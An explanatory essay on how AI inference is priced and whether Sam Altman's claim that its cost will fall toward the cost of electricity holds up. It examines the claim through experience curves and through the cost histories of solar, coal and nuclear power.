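# Experience curves and whether AI inference costs will keep falling toward energy costs

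## What inference costs, and the claim that its price will approach the cost of electricity

Inference is the running of a trained artificial intelligence model to produce an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Companies charge for it by the amount used, and the price of an answer of a given quality has dropped steeply since 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects the price to keep falling until inference costs little more than the electricity that runs the computers. Whether he is right depends on what goes into the cost and on which price he means, since people use "price" for several different things.

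### How a model produces text, and how companies charge for it

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to calculate which piece of text should come next. To train the model, a developer runs it over an enormous amount of text and keeps adjusting the parameters until the output is good. Training costs the same however many questions the finished model answers, while the cost of inference, which means running the finished model, recurs with every use. During inference, the model takes in the user's text, calculates the next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

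A token is a piece of text that OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts at about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Input tokens are what the user sends, which may include long documents and the earlier part of a conversation. Output tokens are what the model writes. Many models also write reasoning tokens, which are rough working that the user never sees. OpenAI charges for these as output, so a user can pay for several pages of text to get a two-line answer.

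Developers pay to use these models by the token, at separate rates for input and output. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for Anthropic's top public model. Output costs more, largely because a model can process a whole input at once but has to write its answer one token at a time.

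The charge for tokens is the number used multiplied by the price per token. Anthropic's *Pricing* works through a one-hour coding session on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The session uses 50,000 input tokens, which cost 25 cents, and 15,000 output tokens, which cost 37.5 cents. An 8-cent charge for the hour of running time brings the total to 70.5 cents. At the current top rates of $8 and $40, the same tokens would cost $1, before any charge for running time.

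A single model can have many list prices. If 40,000 of those input tokens repeat text that the model has recently processed, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal rate for them, and the price of the session drops to 52.5 cents. Speed affects the price more. OpenAI takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra's rates for background work that can wait up to eight hours, and charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service (six times from March 2027). So a million output tokens from the same model can cost $24 or $120, depending on how long the customer will wait.

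### Four prices that are easy to confuse

People often quote the list price of a token, probably because it is public and exact. But customers want a task done, such as checking a contract or repairing a program, and the number of tokens a task takes varies from model to model.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have the same price per token on Anthropic's price list, but Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. A customer who moved the same documents from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could therefore pay about a third more. The amount of reasoning a model does, which OpenAI lets customers choose, can also change the total cost without changing the price per token, according to OpenAI's rate card for businesses.

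The fixed-capability price avoids this problem by holding quality constant. It is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a set level of performance, such as a given score on a mathematics test. It can fall when a company cuts its rates or when a new small model can do what only a large one could do before. On OpenAI's business rate card, the small GPT-6 Luna costs 50 cents per million output tokens, an eightieth of the standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's rate hardly matters for jobs that Luna can do well enough.

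The frontier price is the price of a task done by the most capable model available at the time. These models get better each year and often use more tokens per task, so the frontier price can rise even while the price of a fixed level of capability falls sharply.

The last measure is the provider's own cost, which is what the company spends on chips, power and other inputs to produce the tokens. Outsiders mostly have to estimate it. A list price may be far above this cost, or below it if the company is trying to gain market share.

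An invented example shows how far these can drift apart. A law firm pays for a model to check contracts. In the first year the best model charges $20 per million output tokens and writes 2,000 tokens per contract. In the second year a better model charges $10, but it reasons at length and writes 12,000 tokens per contract. Meanwhile a small new model, at $2 per million, matches the first year's quality with 2,000 tokens. (The example leaves out input tokens.)

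| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| List price of the best model, per million output tokens | $20 | $10 |
| Provider's own cost for those million tokens | $10 | $8 |
| Frontier price, per contract | 4 cents | 12 cents |
| Fixed-capability price, per contract at year-one quality | 4 cents | 0.4 cents |

The list price has halved, but the firm's bill has tripled if it stays with the best model. A firm that accepts last year's quality pays a tenth of what it did. The provider's costs have fallen by only a fifth, so most of the cut in the list price came out of its margin. "The price of AI" can therefore be correctly described as having halved, tripled or fallen tenfold, depending on which price is measured.

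### What a token's price consists of

The price of a token breaks down as follows:

price per token = (hourly cost of the chip, apart from energy ÷ tokens produced per hour) + energy cost per token + margin

The hourly cost of the chip includes the processor, memory, network equipment and a share of the building, with the purchase price spread over the hours of the chip's working life. Margin is what remains of the price after the two costs. It has to pay for training the model, research and free use of the service before any of it is profit, and it is negative when a company sells below cost. The equation holds by definition because margin is a remainder, so it cannot predict anything, but it shows which part of the price a given improvement can reduce.

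The energy term has some structure of its own. Suppose a chip costs C dollars an hour apart from energy and produces N tokens an hour. Suppose too that it draws W kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and that electricity costs p dollars per kilowatt-hour. The chip then uses W × p dollars of electricity in an hour, and the provider's cost per token is

C/N + Wp/N = (C + Wp)/N

while electricity's share of that cost is

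Wp/(C + Wp).

N cancels out of the second expression. Software that gets more tokens per hour from the same chip makes tokens cheaper, but it cuts the chip term and the energy term by the same factor, so electricity's share stays the same. (This is an approximation, since a busier chip usually draws somewhat more power.) Electricity's share rises only if the hourly cost of the chip falls relative to the hourly cost of its power.

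In a made-up example, a chip costs $9 an hour apart from energy and uses $1 of electricity an hour. If new software lets it produce a hundred times as many tokens, the cost per token falls a hundredfold, and electricity is still a tenth of it. If instead the chip becomes free and the software doesn't change, the cost per token falls tenfold and then stops falling, because only the electricity is left to pay for.

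### Altman's claim

Altman made the claim in parts during 2025, starting with the rate at which costs fall. In his essay *Three Observations*, posted on 9 February, Altman (2025) wrote that the cost of using "a given level of AI" falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He compared this with Moore's law for computer chips, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months. Over three years, Moore's law yields a factor of four and Altman's rate a factor of a thousand, which would cut the cost of the one-dollar coding session to a tenth of a cent.

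He describes a fall in the price of a fixed level of capability, but his evidence is the list price per token of two OpenAI models. He says this price fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Using list prices this way is reasonable if GPT-4o was at least as good as GPT-4 and needed no more tokens for the same work, though he does not argue this in the essay. A 150-fold fall in roughly 16 months is about fortyfold a year, much steeper than his figure of tenfold a year, so he must have based that figure on broader evidence than this pair of models, or on a rough judgement.

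In another of his three observations, Altman says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the resources needed. Some of those resources go into inference. The price of a task on the best available model could therefore stay level or rise, which Altman's essay does not rule out, even as last year's capability gets ten times cheaper.

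The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143* records Altman telling senators on 8 May 2025 that the cost of AI would converge to the cost of energy. Senator Ted Budd had asked how federal policy could encourage AI development in the United States, and Altman answered that energy mattered most. He said robots would eventually make the chips and network equipment more and more cheaply, "but an electron is an electron". He was asking Congress to treat energy as a strategic investment, which may partly explain his bluntness.

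Altman makes the claim more fully in *The Gentle Singularity*, posted on 10 June 2025. He imagines people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots then run the whole supply chain, from digging minerals and driving trucks to operating factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. As data centre production is automated, he writes, the cost of intelligence should eventually "converge to near the cost of electricity". He adds that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a price chosen here for illustration, one dollar would buy the electricity for nearly thirty thousand queries.

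The argument is that C in the price equation has no obvious lower limit. A chip's price covers labour, machinery, materials and other companies' profits. If machines do the labour and also make the machinery, each round of production makes the next one cheaper. A calculation on a given chip, however, takes the same energy no matter who built the chip. If C shrinks towards zero and competition between sellers pushes the margin towards zero too, the price approaches Wp/N. Altman does not discuss the margin, but it must shrink for his conclusion to hold for the prices customers pay. He also gives no date, and both statements of the claim contain the word "eventually".

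Even if the robots arrive, electricity's share of the cost may not rise. That share depends on C relative to Wp, and robots that can build chip plants can presumably build solar farms and power stations too. Altman himself expects both energy and intelligence to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. If automation makes power cheaper as quickly as it makes chips cheaper, the share does not change. The convergence requires chips to get cheaper faster than electricity does, and "an electron is an electron" doesn't establish that they will.

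### Two readings of the claim

"The cost of AI will converge to the cost of electricity" can mean that electricity will become most of the cost, which is what Altman told the Senate. It can also suggest that the cost will become negligible, which he has also said. *The Gentle Singularity* ends by calling "intelligence too cheap to meter" well within grasp, meaning so cheap that a supplier would not bother to measure how much each customer used. The following month, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying "we're about to deliver on" it.

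Neither reading implies the other. With the invented $9 chip, the hundredfold gain from software made tokens close to free but left electricity at a tenth of the cost. Making the chip free left electricity as the entire cost but made tokens only ten times cheaper, which is one year's progress at Altman's rate. Any further fall would require more tokens per kilowatt-hour or cheaper electricity. Utilities meter electricity, and although a single chat query uses too little for anyone to notice the charge, a company running thousands of AI agents day and night would still have a large power bill. Altman's remark to the senators that energy will limit how much AI there can be also fits poorly with the second reading, because people usually have to pay for something scarce that everyone wants. He can hold both views if he expects energy itself to become nearly free, and *The Gentle Singularity*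 suggests that he does.

The difference matters for safety because some capabilities are dangerous, such as skilled help with a cyberattack or with making a pathogen, and more people can afford such help as its fixed-capability price falls. The second reading is the important one here, because what an attacker can afford depends on the total bill and hardly at all on the share that goes to electricity.

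## Experience curves and how well they predict costs

Altman expects electricity to become most of the cost of inference, which would require the hourly cost of a chip to fall a long way. He expects it to fall because each round of production will make the next one cheaper. Engineers and economists have studied this pattern, called the experience curve or Wright's law, since the 1930s, and several groups have tested how well it forecasts costs.

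### The formula

An experience curve relates the cost of one unit of a product to the number of units made so far:

c(x) = a·x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, which means every unit ever made and not just this year's output. The cost of a unit at that point is c(x), the cost of the first unit is a, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however large x already is, so every doubling cuts the cost by the same fraction:

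learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. A product that starts at $100 then costs $80 after one doubling of total production, $64 after two and about $11 after ten, because 0.8^10 is about 0.107. After ten doublings, total production is 1,024 times what it was at the start. A new industry gets through its first few doublings quickly, but an old one may need decades to double its total again. Engineers use the formula even for products that have hardly been produced yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, applies it to the magnets and lasers of fusion power plants.

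At a 20% learning rate, costs fall tenfold after a little over ten doublings of cumulative production, or an increase of about 1,300 times. Altman says AI costs fall tenfold every year. If he is right, either the learning rate for AI is far above 20%, or something other than production experience is causing most of the fall.

### From one aircraft factory to whole industries

Theodore Wright proposed the rule in 1936 in a paper on the cost of airplanes. For one model of aircraft made in one plant, the labour needed per plane fell as the plant built more of them, because workers got used to the process and materials and had better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, not improvements that came from new designs.

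Later researchers applied the rule to whole industries instead of single plants, and to successions of designs instead of one fixed design. A modern curve for solar panels therefore includes the work of laboratories and equipment makers as well as what people learned on the factory floor. Early studies often found a learning rate near 20%. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, attribute that agreement to a biased sample. Learning rates vary greatly across their own collection of 51 products and technologies, which ranges from beer to transistors. The table converts some of their estimates into percentages.

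| Product | Years of data | Change in cost per year | Growth of cumulative production per year | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 19 | −45% | 84% | 47% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 79% | 44% |
| DRAM (computer memory chips) | 37 | −36% | 89% | 38% |
| Solar modules | 41 | −11% | 37% | 23% |
| Primary aluminium | 39 | −2% | 10% | 13% |
| Wind turbines | 19 | −4% | 43% | 5% |
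| Milk | 78 | −2% | 0.7% | 83% |

Computer hardware combined high learning rates with very fast growth, which made transistors and memory more than a third cheaper every year for nearly four decades. These are averages over long historical series, so they don't show how fast chips are getting cheaper now.

The solar trend has continued in newer data. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, find that module costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990 and were about $260 per kilowatt of capacity in 2023. The cost of everything else in a solar plant, including installation and permits, has fallen at about the same rate.

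The strangest entry is milk, which is tracked using a proxy for cost. The proxy improved by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year, so a doubling would take about a century. Together, these rates imply a learning rate of 83%, higher than for any chip. Dairy farming probably got cheaper for reasons that had little to do with cumulative production, but the learning rate includes all of the improvement.

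### A rival rule based on time

The main alternative leaves production out. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

c(t) = c₀·e^(−mt)

where t is time in years, c₀ is the cost at the start and m is the yearly rate of decline. Gordon Moore's original prediction concerned the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers now use his name for any steady exponential fall. Altman's yearly tenfold fall is a rule of this kind, although his argument about robots depends on production.

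In practice the two rules are very hard to tell apart. Devendra Sahal explained why in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, so that x(t) = x₀·e^(rt). Putting this into the experience curve gives

c = a·(x₀·e^(rt))^(−b) = (a·x₀^(−b))·e^(−brt)

The part in brackets at the front is a constant, so cost falls exponentially with time, at the rate m = b·r. As long as its production grows at a steady rate, an industry that follows Wright's law exactly will therefore also follow Moore's law exactly. Conversely, if costs fall at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to production, and production also grows at a steady rate, plotting cost against production will give a perfect experience curve with b = m/r.

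For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate b at 0.380 and r at 0.318. Their product implies that cost falls at a rate of 0.121 a year, which matches the rate they measure directly from prices. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked Sahal's identity across 62 technologies and found that b was close to m/r for almost all of them, because production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case.

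Booms and slumps do little to distinguish the two rules, because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths them out. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the yearly growth of primary aluminium output has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, compared with 4 for the growth of cumulative output.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when growth changes permanently. Suppose a product now costs $100 and has a learning rate of 20%. Its cumulative production has doubled every two years, so its cost has fallen by about 11% a year. Moore's law puts the cost in ten years at $33, whether or not growth changes. Wright's law also gives $33 if growth continues as before, but it gives $11 if cumulative production starts doubling every year. If annual output stops growing and stays level, the next three doublings take about three, six and twelve years, and Wright's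 law gives $62.

Solar power is nearing the point where Moore's law and Wright's law predict different costs. At current growth rates, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slower growth. The gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either forecast, and they still regard the choice between the rules as an open question.

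Whether costs fall with time or with production could matter sooner for AI, because spending on chips and data centres is unlikely to keep growing at its recent pace for decades. If that growth slowed, the price of computing would fall more slowly if costs depend on production, but the trend would not change if they depend on time.

### Testing the rules on the past

A curve that fits old data well may still forecast badly. Researchers usually test for this by hindcasting. They pick a past year, fit the curve only to data from before that year, forecast the years that followed and compare the forecasts with what happened.

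Nagy and colleagues did this with six rules and the same 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data on production and on cost or price. Besides Wright's law and Moore's law, they tried Wright's law with a one-year delay and a rule in which cost depends only on the current year's output, as it would if only economies of scale mattered. The fifth rule combined economies of scale with experience, and the sixth, due to the economist William Nordhaus, combined experience with time.

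Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The rule based on yearly output did worse over short periods, but not by much, which suggests that scale accounts for a good part of what people call learning. Nordhaus's combined rule fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Time and cumulative production rise together so closely that the fit could divide the cost decline between them almost arbitrarily. Differences in predictability between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the rules.

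Lafond and colleagues ran a similar comparison of Wright's law and Moore's law on their 51 technologies. They assumed that the forecaster already knew the industry's future production, which favored Wright's law, but it still predicted costs only slightly better than Moore's law. When one rule predicted costs that were too low for a technology, the other usually did too. A real forecaster has to estimate future production first, and errors in that estimate could easily erase the small advantage of Wright's law.

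### How wide an honest ten-year forecast is

A single line on a chart doesn't show how uncertain these forecasts are. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how the uncertainty should grow over time. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it falls by an average amount, plus or minus a random shock whose effect is permanent. If solar panel prices end a year above the trend, the next forecast starts from that higher price and doesn't assume a return to the old trend line.

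In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error is approximately

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m now stands for the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, τ, comes from new shocks piling up. The second, τ²/m, comes from having measured the trend wrongly, since a small mistake in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast.

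They tested this on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which made the squared errors about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, so they added a correction.

The correction makes a large difference to a ten-year forecast. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used an average fall of about 10% a year, yearly shocks of about 15% and 33 past changes. With these figures, their corrected formula gives a module that costs $1 today a median price of 37 cents in ten years. The 95% range runs from 9 cents to $1.53, so it includes price rises. The range is wide partly because module prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimate of the yearly shocks.

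Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger shocks, which makes their ranges wider. The same calculation with their figures for DRAM gives a median fall of about ninetyfold over ten years, with a 95% range from about 2.5-fold to more than 3,000-fold.

A short record makes forecasts even less reliable. The steep fall in AI prices dates from 2023, which gives about three yearly changes. In a ten-year forecast based on three changes, the term for error in the estimated trend is 33 and the term for future shocks is 10. With 33 years of solar data, the trend term is only 3. Three years of prices are too few to establish the long-run rate, even if the shocks are of ordinary size.

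These ranges may also be too optimistic about technological progress. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. That was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve, but a forecaster in 1970, say, could not have known which ones to remove. The tests therefore show how well the method works for a technology that keeps improving, but provide much less evidence about the chance that it will stop. Even among the technologies they kept, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

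Forecasts of this type already inform arguments about very large investments. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) compare three scenarios for the world's energy system, using a method validated on more than 50 technologies. In their model, the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen) depend on how much of each the world builds. They conclude that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would probably save trillions of dollars, even before counting damage from climate change. Their case for moving fast is strongest if building more of a technology makes it cheaper, which a correlation between production and cost cannot establish.

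### Does production cut costs, or do falling costs raise production?

When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, as Altman expects with AI. Falling costs can therefore increase output, although the experience curve treats rising output as the cause of falling costs.

Nordhaus showed with a small model how badly this can mislead. Suppose that experience has no effect at all, and that costs fall by 10% a year thanks to outside progress such as better materials and machine tools. Suppose also that demand grows by 10% a year on its own, and that every 1% cut in price raises sales by a further 1%. Sales then grow by about 20% a year while costs fall by 10%. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will find a neat curve with b = 0.5, a learning rate of 29%, although production has done nothing. (The numbers here are invented, but the result follows from Nordhaus's equations.)

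Research spending causes a similar problem. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that if a company invests in research while its output grows, a curve with production as its only variable will count the savings from research as savings from production experience.

To separate cause from effect, researchers need a case in which production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American arms production during the Second World War. The government ordered tanks and planes in response to events on the battlefield, and it cared more about speed than price. Cumulative production usually moves in step with time, but here it did not, because output rose sharply, levelled off and then fell.

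One of their examples is an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 that September and had dropped dramatically by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. Economies of scale alone would have made the cars more expensive again when output dropped, so something that accumulates, either experience or outside progress, must have contributed to the decline in labour.

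The study combined three sets of records. The first gave monthly labour hours per unit in 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second came from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the U.S. National Archives, which listed an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products. The third consisted of price indices for contracts in different branches of the War Department. For each set, the researchers estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with cumulative production and how much with the passage of time, which stands in for all progress unrelated to making that product.

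| Records | Learning rate, after allowing for time | Share of the cost decline that went with time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 14% | 33% |
| Cost of 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed about equally to the fall in costs, so experience cut costs by less than a simple curve would suggest. When they fitted the labour data in the traditional way, without accounting for time, they got Wright's old figure of a 20% drop per doubling of cumulative production.

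The even split is uncertain. The share associated with time ranged from a third to three fifths across the sets of records, and varied far more across individual products. For the contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers let each branch have its own time trend, though with so few series the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original result. The researchers had to estimate how much of each product American factories had made before the war. They also had no monthly figures for research spending on each product, so the effect attributed to experience may partly reflect that spending. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, while solar panels and AI chips change design every few years, so the split could be quite different for them.

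Ethan Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, doubts that wartime orders were as independent of cost as studies of this period tend to assume. The military may have chosen how many bombers it needed for strategic reasons, but it gave the contracts to the plants it expected to deliver fastest. In *Learning by Necessity* (2023), he finds clear signs of this reverse causation in the standard learning regressions for aircraft plants. To avoid this problem, he estimated the demand on each plant from the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. The efficiency of any one fighter plant, for example, is unlikely to have caused a rush of orders for fighters in general.

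After this correction, each extra 1% of demand still raised an average plant's productivity by about a third of a percent, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital. But the gains were concentrated in plants already running close to their limits. In the year after a rise in demand, their productivity grew 60% to 100% more than that of plants with spare capacity. The plants near their limits switched from building planes almost by hand to production lines, sent more work to outside suppliers and did more to reduce absences and resignations. Plants learn this way in response to pressure, and one with spare capacity could meet new orders without doing so. If Ilzetzki is right, the same number of extra units can cut costs a lot in one factory and hardly at all in another, which the formula c(x) = a·x^(−b) cannot represent.

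## Technologies whose costs stopped falling

Another limitation of the simple experience curve, c(x) = a·x^(−b), is that it approaches zero as production grows, as if every part of a product's cost could keep shrinking. Most products need some input, such as a fuel or a raw material, that does not get cheaper with experience. This hardly matters while that input is a small share of the cost, but its share grows as everything else gets cheaper, until it makes up most of the cost.

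### How a cost floor arises

The usual way to allow for this is to add a constant to the curve:

c(x) = m + a·x^(−b)

Here m is the cost of the part that does not get cheaper, and a is now the first-unit cost of only the part that does. The cost stays above m, the cost floor, however large cumulative production x becomes.

Suppose the first unit of a product costs $100, of which $10 is fixed and the other $90 falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. After three doublings, the $90 has fallen to $46, so a unit costs $56. If the whole $100 had fallen at that rate, a unit would cost $51.

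| Doublings of production | Cost on the simple curve | Cost with a $10 floor | Floor's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 10% |
| 3 | $51 | $56 | 18% |
| 10 | $11 | $20 | 51% |
| 20 | $1 | $11 | 91% |

After three doublings the two costs differ by about a tenth. Solar module prices typically deviate from their trend by more than that in a single year, so an analyst could not easily tell which curve a product was following. After ten doublings the difference is nearly twofold. The slowdown is gradual, from an 18% cut in total cost at the first doubling to an 11% cut at the tenth, so an analyst could easily attribute it to a few bad years.

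A floor can also move. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024), which compares two kinds of battery, uses a version of the formula in which m changes over time. In *Learning only buys you so much*, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) argued that the cost of essential materials put a practical lower limit on lithium battery prices. Ordinary experience curves predicted prices below $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage by 2030, which they called unrealistic. Their limit applied to the standard car battery of the time, which contained nickel and cobalt, and they recommended moving away from both metals. The blog post *Batteries and Learning Curves* recounts how car makers have since done so by shifting towards iron phosphate cells, which saved a lot of money.

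### Coal power and the price of American electricity

A coal-fired power station can't switch to a design that needs no coal. That makes it the closest precedent for Altman's claim, which is also about a product whose equipment gets cheaper while its energy does not. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed what this electricity cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006. Slightly simplified, their equation is

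cost per kilowatt-hour = maintenance and operation + (price of coal + transport) ÷ (energy in the coal × efficiency) + yearly cost of the plant ÷ kilowatt-hours produced in the year

Efficiency is the fraction of the coal's energy that the plant turns into electricity. The yearly cost of the plant is its construction cost, with interest, spread over 30 years.

The cost of coal-fired electricity, in 2006 money, fell from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to about 3 cents in 1970. Better efficiency accounted for 55% of the fall. The earliest plants converted less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by the 1960s the average plant converted about a third. Another 26% came from using the plants more fully, which spread their cost over more electricity. Construction cost per kilowatt fell more than fivefold, but this accounted for only 12% of the decline. Coal became slightly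 more expensive.

For most of a century, the fuel cost of a kilowatt-hour fell steeply although coal did not get cheaper, because each ton came to produce about ten times as much electricity. Efficiency rose from 3% to a third, so another tenfold gain is impossible. The steam cycle in current designs limits efficiency to about 46%, even before losses in the boiler and turbine. The American average has stayed at 32–34% since about 1960, although averages in Europe and Japan kept rising. Raising the American average from 33% to 43% would cut the fuel cost by only 23%.

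Once efficiency stalled, the fuel cost depended mainly on the price of coal. McNerney and colleagues tested more than a century of coal prices and could not distinguish them from a random walk without drift, in which prices rise and fall with no lasting trend. They suggest this is because coal is a traded commodity. If buyers and sellers could foresee a steady fall in its price, they would act on the forecast and remove the pattern. Trading does not cancel out gains in knowledge of how to build a power station in this way, so that knowledge can accumulate for decades.

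McNerney and colleagues conclude that the cost of coal puts a "fluctuating floor" under the cost of coal power. Farmer and Lafond call the fuel cost a "hard bound" and put it at about 40% of the total. At that share, if power stations cost nothing to build, staff or maintain, the electricity would still cost about 40% of what it does now, and any further fall would have to come from spending less on fuel.

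However, the floor alone did not cause the reversal of the 1970s. Construction costs doubled between 1970 and 1987. Researchers only partly understand why, but longer construction times and new laws requiring pollution controls contributed. Fuel costs rose by 70% between 1970 and 1974, mostly in 1973–74, when the oil embargo made the alternatives to coal more expensive and buyers expected a miners' strike. The cost of generation rose by 131% between 1968 and 1978, and the rise in coal prices alone would have raised it by 64%. Coal prices later fell, but generation still cost 57% more in 2006 than in 1970, almost entirely because of the plants. The floor would limit a future fall in costs if plants started getting cheaper again, but that limit has not been tested in American plants.

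Coal supplied about half of the country's electricity throughout this period, and the average price of electricity from all sources followed much the same path, falling for seven decades until the early 1970s. A forecaster in 1970 would have had 68 years of data on the cost of coal power, far more than anyone has on AI prices. If they had extended the 1902–1970 trend, a fall of 3.3% a year, they would have predicted a cost of about 0.9 cents in 2006. The actual cost was almost 5 cents, more than five times as much.

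Looking at the cost components separately would have shown that, by 1970, the case for expecting costs to keep falling 3.3% a year was already weak. Efficiency gains had produced more than half of the past decline, but the efficiency of American plants had been flat for about ten years. No one could have predicted the oil embargo or the new pollution laws from the cost data.

The pollution controls also changed the product that utilities were building. McNerney and colleagues compare this with Ford's Model T, whose price followed Wright's law closely until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive cars. An experience curve may hold only while the standard a product has to meet stays the same. For AI, this is a reason to expect a smoother curve for the price of a fixed level of capability than for the price of the best model, since the standard for the best model rises every year.

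### Nuclear power and "too cheap to meter"

Altman's phrase "intelligence too cheap to meter" adapts one from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, who told science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. Defenders of the nuclear industry later said that he meant fusion, which the government was then working on in secret. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said the day might be close.

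Power companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium had cost nothing, customers would still have paid for the power station, its staff and the wires to their homes.

*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost of building a nuclear reactor, per watt of capacity, rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s, and at least twofold in France. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction.

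France is the more surprising case, because conditions there were close to ideal for learning. A single state utility, EDF, built 58 reactors in three standard sizes, under central planning and stable regulation. Yet Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, estimated that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt to build as the first, after inflation. He attributes most of the increase to design changes. EDF moved to bigger reactors, French firms reworked the American design they had licensed, and the last four reactors used an entirely new French design. The cost of running the reactors stayed flat.

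Grubler had to infer the cost of each reactor from EDF's total annual spending, and his estimate of the increase ranged from threefold to 4.2-fold depending on how he assumed spending was spread over the years of construction. In 2012 the French national audit office published actual construction costs. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used these to show that costs had risen by an average of 3.8% a year, compared with 9% in Grubler's estimates. His estimates were close for the early reactors but too high for the late ones.

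Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell as EDF repeated the same type of reactor, but its total experience with reactors brought no saving. This is plausible but hard to establish from so little data. The audit office reported costs for pairs of reactors, which leaves only 29 data points. Size, construction time and total experience also increased together, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects, and they used a method that first combines correlated variables.

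Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus argued that researchers had generalised too much from two countries. Their 2016 study, which they summarise in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They found that construction costs had risen much less in many countries and had fallen continuously in South Korea, and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

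Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, answered that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from its nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also objected to the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest, because slow construction adds interest and interest is a large part of a reactor's cost. They said the French audit figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other expenses. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque relied on the same audit, so their costs may be too low. The growth rate they estimated would be too low only if the missing expenses fell more heavily on the later reactors.

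Liu and colleagues find that the cost of building nuclear reactors in China had halved by the early 2000s and has been roughly stable since. They credit standard designs, steady regulation and domestic manufacturing of parts. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States. Liu and colleagues also note that French auditors in 2025 put the overnight cost of France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, at more than $10 per watt.

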